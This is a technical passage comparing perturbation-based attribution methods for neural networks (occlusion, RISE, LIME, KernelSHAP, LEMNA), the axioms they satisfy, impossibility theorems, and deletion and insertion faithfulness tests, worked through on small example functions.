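Perturbation methods change parts of an input, run the network again and record how the output changes. They use only the network's outputs, so an analyst can apply them to a detector that a vendor offers as an online service. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, warn that such methods can miss information in the network's structure. They add that many security systems compute predictions and explanations in the same place, where the weights are available anyway.

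The saturating function of the previous section equals min(1, x₁ + x₂). At the input (2, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), it outputs 1 if at least one feature is present and 0 if both are absent. A malware detector that flagged every app requesting at least one of two permissions would behave the same way.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, and measures how far the output falls:

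aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with feature i replaced)

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

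Each score comes from a direct experiment on the network. For the saturating function, however, the scores are (0, 0), because either feature alone keeps the output at 1. Occlusion therefore misses features that can substitute for each other. It also double-counts features that work only together. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the scores are (1, 1) and add up to twice the output. Removing features in pairs would reveal both problems, but 135 features would require testing 9,045 pairs.

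### RISE

RISE removes many parts of an image at once, at random. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a 7 by 7 grid and switch each cell on or off with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image with smooth edges, shift it by a random amount and multiply the image by it, which darkens the cells that are off. After N such masks M₁, …, M_N, the score of pixel i is

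aᵢ = (1 / (N · E[M])) Σₖ F(x masked by Mₖ) · Mₖ(i)

where Mₖ(i) is the brightness that mask k leaves at pixel i and E[M] is its average. If the masks are purely on or off, this estimates the mean output when the pixel is kept, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out.

For the saturating function, the output is 1 whenever a given feature is kept, so RISE gives (1, 1). These scores do not measure the features' contributions, because a third feature with no effect would score ¾, the average output over all four combinations. RISE scores can therefore rank the pixels of an image, but a positive score does not show that a pixel affected the output.

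### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

1. Represent the input by a list of switches z, each 1 if a part is present and 0 if it is absent. The parts might be words, or superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
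2. Turn off random sets of switches to make N altered inputs, and run the network on each.
3. Give each altered input a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = b + Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ that minimises

Σ π(z) · (F(altered input) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The term Ω penalises complicated models, usually by limiting the number of features in the explanation. The coefficients aᵢ are the scores.

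Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

For the saturating function, suppose LIME uses each of the four combinations once, with σ = 1 and no penalty. The weights are 1 for the full input, 0.37 for each input with one feature missing and 0.14 for the baseline. The best-fitting linear model gives each feature a coefficient of 0.27. It predicts 1.07 at the full input, where the true output is 1. Its coefficients add up to 0.54, so LIME does not satisfy completeness.

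### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory on dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that a random ordering of the features places exactly the members of S before i. The formula thus adds the features one at a time and averages the effect of feature i over all orders.

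The saturating function's two features can be added in two orders. In either order, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of ½, and the scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which applies Shapley values to the model's expected output when only some features are known. They proved that, for a given value function v, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores satisfy completeness, absent features receive 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. The theorem does not determine which v to use.

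The exact formula needs the output for 2^d combinations, so Lundberg and Lee also introduced an estimate, KernelSHAP. It fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, but with no penalty and with the weight

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

This weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the linear model must match the network exactly at those two points. For four features, combinations with one or three present have a weight of 0.25, and those with two have 0.125. KernelSHAP therefore gives a nearly empty input as much weight as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME gives more weight to the nearly complete one. For the saturating function, the exact matches require b = 0 and a₁ + a₂ = 1. The other two combinations both have output 1 and equal weight, so the best fit is a₁ = a₂ = ½.

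KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values if it includes every combination of features, and an estimate if it includes only a sample. *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes two common ways to improve the sample. One is to run each combination together with its opposite, in which the present and absent features are swapped, and the other is to favour combinations in which very few or very many features are present. *PolySHAP* (2026) makes the estimates more accurate by adding terms for interactions between features to the linear model.

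### LEMNA

A single linear model may fit poorly if the network's output bends sharply near the input. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed a method for security data that fits a mixture of K linear models:

F(x) ≈ Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ), with Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ S for each k

Here πₖ is the weight of model k, βₖ is its list of coefficients and εₖ is its error term. The condition, called fused lasso, limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ. It suits data such as program code, where a byte's meaning depends on the bytes beside it.

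LEMNA blanks out random features to make altered inputs and runs the network on them. It then alternates between assigning these samples to the K linear models and refitting each model to its own samples, until the result settles. Finally, it picks the linear model that best describes the network near the original input and ranks the features by that model's coefficients. In one example, a network correctly identified the byte 83 as the start of a function, and LEMNA ranked the byte 90 just before it as the most important feature.

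Guo and colleagues used N = 500 and K = 6. They set S to 0.0001 for program code and to 10,000 for PDF malware, whose features depend less on their neighbours. The larger value hardly restricts the coefficients. With 135 PDF features, the mixture has up to 810 coefficients to estimate from 500 samples, so quite different explanations may fit about equally well.

For the saturating function, one linear model with a constant term can fit the three combinations where the output is 1, and a second can fit the baseline. The first model has zero slope for both inputs, so LEMNA would give attributions of (0, 0).

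### What replaces a missing feature

Few networks accept an input with a feature missing, so the analyst must substitute a value for it. The choice of value is part of the method because it can change the attributions. For example, using 1 instead of 0 as the substitute for each feature of the saturating function changes the Shapley values from (½, ½) to (0, 0), because the output is already 1 at the baseline.

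For images, common replacements are black, grey, blur and the average of neighbouring pixels, none of which is neutral. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) found that masking unimportant regions of medical images pushed a network's predictions towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. An attribution method could wrongly attribute this effect of the mask to the content of the masked region. For networks that read images as a series of tokens, another option is to stop the network from attending to the missing tokens instead of painting over part of the image. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does this because black pixels still carry information.

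For tabular data, software often replaces the removed features with values from other examples. KernelSHAP takes these values from rows of a background dataset and averages the model's outputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) lists a variant that uses only examples with a particular model output. For a malware detector, scores computed against a background of benign apps would explain why the detector called an app malicious rather than benign.

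Filling gaps left by removed features independently may create impossible combinations when features are related. One alternative, the conditional approach, fills each gap with values that fit the features still present. This can credit a feature that the network ignores. Suppose that a network outputs x₁, that x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, and that both average 0. For the input (1, 1), filling gaps independently gives Shapley values of (1, 0). Under the conditional approach, knowing either feature is enough to determine the output, so each receives ½.

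Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over whether to use the conditional approach or independent replacement. Some researchers reject the conditional approach because it confuses association with causation. Others reject independent replacement because it tests the model on inputs that never occur. If the aim is to report what the network did, independent replacement is the better choice because it assigns no credit to unused features, but it may describe how the network behaves on nonsensical inputs.

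*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that simulate physical systems, found that maps made with a zero baseline differed greatly from maps made with a mean baseline. It recommends reporting the baseline with every attribution.

### How features are grouped

Grouping pixels into superpixels limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding superpixels cannot reveal this rule, because the tone covers the whole picture.

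Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested ways of grouping pixels for LIME on a network that sorts scanned invoices, budgets and other documents. They repeated each explanation with new random samples and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical rankings. Agreement was 0.43 for superpixels from one standard algorithm, 0.79 for another, 0.93 for boxes drawn around blocks of text and 0.98 for a 4 by 4 grid. When a grid was added around the text boxes, agreement fell from 0.84 with 4 by 4 cells to 0.62 with 30 by 10, probably because LIME had more coefficients to estimate. Explanations based on text groupings showed that the network relied on identification codes printed on the pages, which superpixels often obscured.

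Rounding numbers is another kind of grouping. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then replaced each age with the midpoint of an age band. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of people. But for 45 to 94 per cent, the KernelSHAP score for age changed greatly while the class stayed the same. The ranking of the features barely changed. Part of the effect is legitimate, because Patel proved that the procedure amounts to explaining the same model at a slightly different age.

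### Sample size, distance and repeated runs

RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA all draw random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. More samples reduce the difference. In Patel's experiment, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP, but KernelSHAP ran the model 12 times as often. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking of features more than rounding the ages did.

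*Verified SHAP* (2026), which computes exact Shapley values for small networks, notes that a single KernelSHAP run does not indicate how much the estimate varies from run to run. Fixing the random seed makes the runs identical but does not remove the error. Repeating the explanation with several seeds shows which differences between features are larger than the noise.

LIME also depends on how near the samples must lie. With all four combinations of the saturating function, there is no randomness, but the scores still change with the kernel width:

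| Kernel width σ | LIME scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.02, 0.02) |
| 1 | (0.27, 0.27) |
| 2 | (0.44, 0.44) |
| Very large | (½, ½) |

The baseline, the only point at which the output falls, gets almost no weight from a narrow kernel and full weight from a wide one. No width is correct in general, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that choosing one is especially hard when there are many features.

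### Why a low LIME weight differs from a low SHAP value

For numerical features, LIME can vary the values instead of switching the features off. Its coefficients are then slopes, which the usual software gives per standard deviation of the feature. SHAP values are differences from a background level, in units of the output.

Suppose a model's predicted probability rises by 0.01 for each year of age, and age has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. For a 40-year-old, the SHAP value for age is 0.01 × (40 − 40) = 0 because the person's age is average, while the LIME weight is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 because the model uses age. The saturating function gives the opposite pattern at (2, 1), where a LIME fit to small changes has slopes of 0 but each feature has a Shapley value of ½.

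A low LIME weight means that changing the feature near its current value would make little difference to the output. A low SHAP value means that replacing a background value with the feature's actual value changes the output little, on average over combinations of the other features. The network may still use the feature in either case.

Patel notes that LIME's standard program for tabular data sorts each numerical feature into quartiles by default, so the weight describes the effect of being in a quartile rather than a slope.

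### The number of model runs

Perturbation methods usually need many more forward passes than gradient methods and LRP, which rarely need more than about 300.

| Method and setting | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64 by 64 square moved 8 pixels at a time across a 224 by 224 image | about 440 |
| LEMNA, as Guo and colleagues used it | 500 |
| LIME, images in the tests by Petsiuk and colleagues | 1,000 |
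| LIME, table of data in Patel's experiment | 5,000 |
| RISE, for two image networks | 4,000 and 8,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 combinations with 40 background rows each | 60,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 features and one baseline | about 1 million |

With a single fixed baseline, KernelSHAP would need 1,500 passes instead of 60,000, but its result would depend on that baseline. The computing time depends mostly on the model. Patel's 60,000 passes took about 2.5 seconds because the model was a small collection of decision trees. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed around 10 minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network with LIME.

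### All methods on the saturating function

The table gives each method's scores for min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (2, 1), where an input of 0 means the feature is absent. Guided Backpropagation also gives (0, 0), and Grad-CAM does not apply because the function has no feature maps.

| Method | Scores | Question that the scores answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | How fast does the output change if this feature changes slightly? |
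| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | about (0.002, 0.002) | What is the average slope around the input? |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | (0, 0) | How much would the feature contribute if its slope at the input held all the way from zero? |
| Integrated gradients | (⅔, ⅓) | How much of the rise comes through this feature as all features grow in proportion from the baseline? |
| DeepLIFT | (⅔, ⅓) | What share of the change at each unit came from this feature? |
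| Occlusion | (0, 0) | How far does the output fall if only this feature is removed? |
| RISE | (1, 1) | What is the average output when this feature is kept? |
| LIME, σ = 1 | (0.27, 0.27) | Which linear trend best fits the altered inputs, with the nearest counting most? |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | How much does adding this feature raise the output, averaged over all orders? |
| LEMNA, with the fit described above | (0, 0) | What is the trend in the linear piece around the input? |

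Suppose a detector flags any app that has at least one of two permissions. For an app with both, occlusion gives each permission a score of zero. A developer can correctly conclude that dropping one permission would not clear the app, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that neither permission mattered. Shapley values, which give each permission ½, would serve the analyst better, though a developer would be wrong to infer from them that dropping one permission would halve the detector's score.

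## What mathematical results say attributions can and cannot show

The methods gave attributions ranging from (0, 0) to (1, 1) for the function min(1, x₁ + x₂). Researchers have tried to narrow the choice with axioms, properties they think any good attribution should have. But a method can satisfy all the usual axioms and still not help answer its user's question.

### The axioms and the methods that satisfy them

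Sundararajan and colleagues built integrated gradients around a set of axioms, and Shapley values rest on a similar set from game theory. Five come up most often:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero score.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
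- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function's output, and the two have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they receive equal scores.
- Implementation invariance: networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions.

Another axiom, often called dummy, gives a score of 0 to any feature that the function does not depend on.

Completeness matters most when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, because it ensures that the scores account for the whole amount. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that linearity suits models that combine the votes of several networks. Implementation invariance reflects the idea that credit belongs to the inputs, so the network's internal wiring should not affect the scores.

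DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. Consider two networks:

G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

H = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

G and H have the same output for every input, including 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). DeepLIFT's simplest rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for G and (2, −1) for H because it divides up the changes inside each network. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both because it depends only on the slopes of the whole function.

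| Method, computed exactly | Completeness | Sensitivity | Linearity | Symmetry | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
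| Shapley values with a fixed baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The axioms that LRP satisfies depend on which of its rules is used. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists LRP with DeepLIFT among the methods that lack implementation invariance, but LRP's basic rule matches gradient times input in ReLU networks, so it has the same properties there.

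Some proofs show that only one method satisfies a given set of axioms. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but any other path between them would also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. Shapley values, which average over several paths, satisfy the same axioms.

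For a fixed value function, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy completeness, symmetry, linearity and dummy. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the three properties Lundberg and Lee listed are not enough to single out Shapley values, because they leave out symmetry. For example, suppose the model computes x₁x₂x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. A method that always adds the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives scores of (0, 0, 1), while Shapley values give each feature ⅓. The method still has all three properties. According to the same paper, Deep SHAP, an approximation that works layer by layer, loses the guarantees because its scores depend on how the network is arranged.

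### Why satisfying the axioms is not enough

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all five axioms but still disagree about min(x₁, x₂). Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, but preferring some of these five over others can't settle this case. The axioms constrain how a method's scores relate to one another and to the function, without reference to what the reader wants to find out.

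*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports classifiers in which a decisive feature has a Shapley value of 0 and an irrelevant one has the largest value. A function F of two binary features, x₁ and x₂, shows how this can happen. F is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, F is 0 if x₂ = 1 and 4 if x₂ = 0. All four inputs are equally common, so the average output is 1.5.

At the input (1, 1), x₁ guarantees an output of 1 regardless of x₂. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and −½ for x₂. x₁ scores 0 because learning it first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, while learning it after x₂ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and these changes average to 0. The dummy axiom does not require a score of 0 for x₂, because x₂ affects the output when x₁ = 0. The scores correctly divide the difference between this output and the average output, but they would mislead someone who wanted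 to know which feature guaranteed the output.

Critics have also questioned the axioms. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that there is no reason for importance to add up when features interact, and that a Shapley value of, say, 7.2 has no clear meaning. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that game theorists have called the additivity axiom, a form of linearity, "mathematically convenient". It also describes a case in which Shapley values divide the output equally among the features, whatever the features' values. For example, if a model multiplies two independent features that each average 0, the inputs (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) both receive the attributions (½, ½).

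*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) rejects completeness and sensitivity as too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts with functions that are 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, which are simple enough to explain with confidence. It then combines the attributions for these functions to get the attribution for a whole model.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

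Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

Consider two functions of a single feature t, with the baseline 0 and the input 1:

- F(t) = t
- G(t) = 3t up to t = 0.5, and 2 − t after it

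Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because there is only one feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 1 − 0 = 1 for both. But at the input, F has a slope of 1 and G has a slope of −1. Integrated gradients gives 1 for G because it averages the slope of 3 over half the line and the slope of −1 over the other half. The attribution therefore cannot show whether a small increase in t would raise or lower the output. Knowing the output as well does not help, because it is 1 in both cases.

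Different models can still have the same attributions at a given input when there is more than one feature. Suppose a model is a sum g(x₁) + h(x₂). By linearity, its attributions are the sum of the attributions for g and h. By dummy and completeness, the score for x₁ is then g(x₁) minus g at the baseline. If g is replaced with another function that has the same values at the input and the baseline, all the scores stay the same.

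To state the result in general, Bilodeau and colleagues treat a question about a model as a statistical test. The test is a rule that looks at the attribution and answers yes or no to a question such as "does the output rise with this feature near the input?" The rule may include an element of chance. Let TPR be its lowest probability of answering yes correctly, over all models for which yes is the right answer. Let TNR be the same for no. The theorem is that

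TPR + TNR ≤ 1

The limit holds in the example because a rule that answers "rises" with probability p when the attribution is 1 will be right with probability p for F and 1 − p for G. These probabilities add up to 1. A coin that lands on yes with probability p achieves the same total without using the attribution.

The theorem requires a model class rich enough to contain such pairs, which neural networks easily are. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the region the question is about, because otherwise the difference between the two outputs would itself be evidence about that region.

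The theorem concerns what a reader can infer from attributions that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete and linear.

### Choosing the question before the method

The theorem covers three common uses of attributions, which Bilodeau and colleagues call end-tasks: describing a model's behaviour near an input, seeking recourse, and finding spurious features, such as a watermark that an image classifier should ignore. The table gives a pair of functions for each use, again with the baseline 0 and the input 1. The function B(t) = 1 − |2t − 1| rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at t = 1.

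| Question | Functions with equal attributions | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Does a small increase in t raise the output? | F and G, both 1 | At t = 1.1, F rises to 1.1 and G falls to 0.9 |
| Would lowering t to 0.6 bring the score up to 1.2? | F and G, both 1 | At t = 0.6, F is 0.6 and G is 1.4 |
| Does the model use t at all? | B and a constant 0, both 0 | At t = 0.5, B is 1 and the constant is 0 |

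The direct checks succeed because each was chosen for a particular question. Bilodeau and colleagues' main recommendation is to start from a concrete task, because they argue that "understanding" a black-box model is not well defined without one. They prove that once the task is fixed, running the model many times can outperform integrated gradients and SHAP.

Some questions can be answered by running the model once more. A loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off $5,000 of debt would reverse a refusal can ask the lender to run the model with that change. Other questions concern a whole region of inputs, such as how often the output rises under small random changes to the input. Running the model on 1,000 such changes estimates this frequency to within about 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The guarantees that Bilodeau and colleagues prove can require about 20,000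 evaluations, which is a lot of computation but less than the 60,000 evaluations that KernelSHAP used in Patel's experiment.

Direct checks require the user to know what to check, and an analyst facing an unfamiliar file with 135 features cannot try every combination of changes. An attribution may still help by suggesting where to begin, and the analyst can then test the suggestion on the model. The theorem does not rule out this use, but it does not guarantee good suggestions either.

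### Restrictions that make attributions informative

The theorem is about worst cases. It compares the lowest success rates over a rich class of models, and the networks people actually train may rarely behave like G. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation with a result about average performance and with experiments in which neural networks trained on real data showed the same failures. It is therefore unsafe to assume that trained networks escape the problem, though these results do not show that every network has it.

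A stronger reply is that users often know something about the model. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the model's slope for that feature exactly. If the output is known either only to rise or only to fall as t increases, the sign of a non-zero attribution shows which it does. G is neither linear nor one-directional. The theorem also does not cover conditional SHAP.

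Restricting the question to how the function behaves near the input can also help. The plain gradient is not complete, and it correctly distinguishes F from G at the input. But it describes a function only very close to that input. For example, t + 0.01 sin(1000t) never differs from t by more than 0.01, yet its slope ranges from −9 to 11.

Günther and colleagues worked out how much a user must know about a model before an explanation is informative about its behaviour on other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the user knows a limit on the model's steepness but not on its curvature, unless the slope is known to be stable around the input. For decision trees, SHAP is informative if the depth is limited, but not if the trees can have any depth. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions on the way to each output can give at most eight different outputs, so learning about one output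 restricts the others.

Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP scores can be uninformative even for additive models, which are often considered the ideal case for SHAP. An additive model's output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, and SHAP gives each feature its function's value minus that function's average. These scores are uninformative if the functions can be trees of any depth. Collecting scores for more inputs does not help, as long as the number of inputs is finite.

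These results use a strict standard, under which an explanation must rule out a possible behaviour with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some behaviours very unlikely. They also concern tabular data, not text or images. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code. For higher-stakes uses, they recommend accompanying an explanation with information about the model's complexity or stability. Even then, an informative explanation may be too weak to support the conclusion a user wants to draw.

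### Ranking features that carry the same information

A separate problem arises when features are collinear, or strongly correlated. In the extreme case, a dataset records the same measurement twice, so x₁ = x₂ in every row. Suppose model A outputs x₁ and model B outputs x₂. Their outputs are identical on all the data, so they are equally accurate. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Each attribution is faithful to its model, but the two rank the features in opposite orders.

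Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this conflict into a theorem about feature rankings. Their rankings use a feature's overall importance in a model, such as the average size of its SHAP values, rather than its score for one output. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score.
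- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the class, including models that differ only in the random seed used for training.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem is that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models, A and B, order the same pair of features, x₁ and x₂, in opposite ways. A complete ranking must put either x₁ or x₂ first, and a stable one must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to either A or B. "Complete" here is unrelated to completeness, the requirement that attributions add up.

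Caraker and colleagues present this as a choice of any two properties out of three, but under their definition of faithfulness, allowing ties does not remove the conflict. A tie between x₁ and x₂ is unfaithful both to A, which gives x₁ the higher score, and to B. Ties help only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking must never reverse the model's order but need not reproduce it.

The proof has been checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The core theorem assumes only that two models with opposite orders exist. The full formalisation contains 305 theorems, and many of the others, including estimates of how large the imbalance between features becomes, rest on further assumptions about how training algorithms use correlated features. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to how often a model uses it, but in tests on tree models the ratio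 between the two varied by roughly 35 to 66 per cent around its mean. Lean can verify what follows from these assumptions, but not whether a particular training process meets them.

How often the problem occurs therefore has to be measured. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 tree-based models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. In 68 per cent of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features swapped order in more than 10 per cent of the models. In a simulation of loan decisions, the main reason given to 43 per cent of rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used. These figures come from tree models and may not carry over to neural networks.

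Correlation between features is not enough to make their ranking unstable. Data from the lender Lending Club had three groups of correlated features, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important, so no pair was unstable. Averaging scores over many models makes rankings steadier and gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores, but it does not always remove the instability. With 25 models trained on credit card data, one pair of monthly bill amounts still swapped order 16 per cent of the time.

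The theorem does not rule out explaining a single, fixed model faithfully. If a bank uses model A, (1, 0) correctly explains its decision, and an average over A and B would be wrong about the model the bank used. But the bank could not conclude that x₁ is a better predictor than x₂, or expect the same explanation after retraining.

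## Testing faithfulness by removing features

The theorems concern whole classes of models. To find out how well an attribution describes one trained network, researchers usually test the network itself. In the most common test, they remove features from an input in order of attribution score, run the network after each removal and record how fast the output falls. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring features first should make the output fall quickly.

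### Measuring how fast the output falls

For images, the test goes by the name of pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, measured the result by the area over the curve. For L removals, it is

area over the curve = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [F(x) − F(x after k removals)], with k = 0, …, L

This is the average fall in the output, which researchers then average over many images. A higher value is better.

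The function f = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ outputs 10 when every input is 1. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the features contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to that output.

| Order of removal | Outputs | Area over the curve | Normalised area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ (correct) | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 6 | 0.375 |
| x₄, x₃, x₂, x₁ (reversed) | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 4 | 0.625 |

The last column is the area under the straight lines joining the outputs (15 or 25) divided by 40, the starting output times the number of removals. This gives 0.375 or 0.625. A random order scores 0.5 on average. The score depends only on the order of removal, so the attributions (4, 3, 2, 1) and (100, 3, 2, 1) get the same score, although the second greatly exaggerates the first feature's contribution.

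Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, introduced a widely used pair of scores. Deletion is the area under the output curve as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-scoring, so a low value is good. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high value is good. In the example, insertion in the correct order gives outputs of 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10 and an area of 0.625. No order can give a higher insertion score on this function, or a deletion score below 0.375. Even the correct order therefore misses the targets in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024), which says insertion should be close to 1 and deletion close to 0. The scores mean little on their own and are mainly useful for comparing methods on the same network and inputs.

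*READ* (2026), which evaluates attributions for video, points out that insertion retains the same regions as removing the least relevant features first. After one insertion, only x₁ is present, as it is after removing x₄, x₃ and x₂. Insertion therefore measures nothing new if the test fills the gaps the same way in both cases. Many researchers instead subtract the area for most-relevant-first removal from the area for least-relevant-first removal. This difference is 0.25 for the correct order, −0.25 for the reversed order and 0 on average for a random order. Achtibat and colleagues used such a difference to compare AttnLRP with other methods.

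For text, researchers often use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020 with the ERASER benchmark. Let R be the set of highest-scoring words. Then

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without R)

sufficiency = F(x) − F(R alone)

If R contains x₁ and x₂ in the example, comprehensiveness is 10 − 3 = 7 and sufficiency is 10 − 7 = 3. A good choice of R has high comprehensiveness, because removing those words greatly lowers the output, and low sufficiency, because those words alone almost produce the output. Some later versions reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better.

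### When features can replace each other

Even a perfectly executed removal test cannot rank the methods on the saturating function min(1, x₁ + x₂). At the input (2, 1), either feature alone keeps the output at 1, so removing the features in either order gives outputs of 1, 1 and 0 and an area under the removal curve of 0.75. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and occlusion therefore tie, although their attributions of (⅔, ⅓), (½, ½) and (0, 0) would lead an analyst to different conclusions.

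Substitutable features can also set insertion against deletion. Consider

f = 4 · max(x₁, x₂) + 3x₃

with all three inputs at 1 and an output of 7. Either of the first two features is enough to produce the 4.

| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.643 | 0.548 |

The first ranking has the best possible insertion score, because x₁ and x₃ together restore the whole output. It also has the worst possible deletion score, because removing x₁ first doesn't change the output while x₂ is still there. Insertion favours a ranking that quickly assembles one sufficient set of features, while deletion favours one that first removes what nothing else can replace. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes the same pattern in tests on images, where methods that did well on deletion did badly on insertion and vice versa.

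### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to removal tests is that they create out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the network's training data and may lower its output even if the removed features were unimportant. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this a major concern with tests that alter inputs without retraining the network. The problem affects text as well as images, and *ICE* (2026) notes that deleting words can degrade any prediction, including one that did not rely on those words.

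*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how unusual the altered images are. It tested how well a standard detector of unusual inputs could tell images from insertion and deletion tests apart from ordinary photographs. For the image network ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.897, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Blacking out pixels may also add evidence instead of removing it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a network that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Blacking out part of a black cat doesn't remove the evidence that the cat is black, and may even raise the network's confidence.

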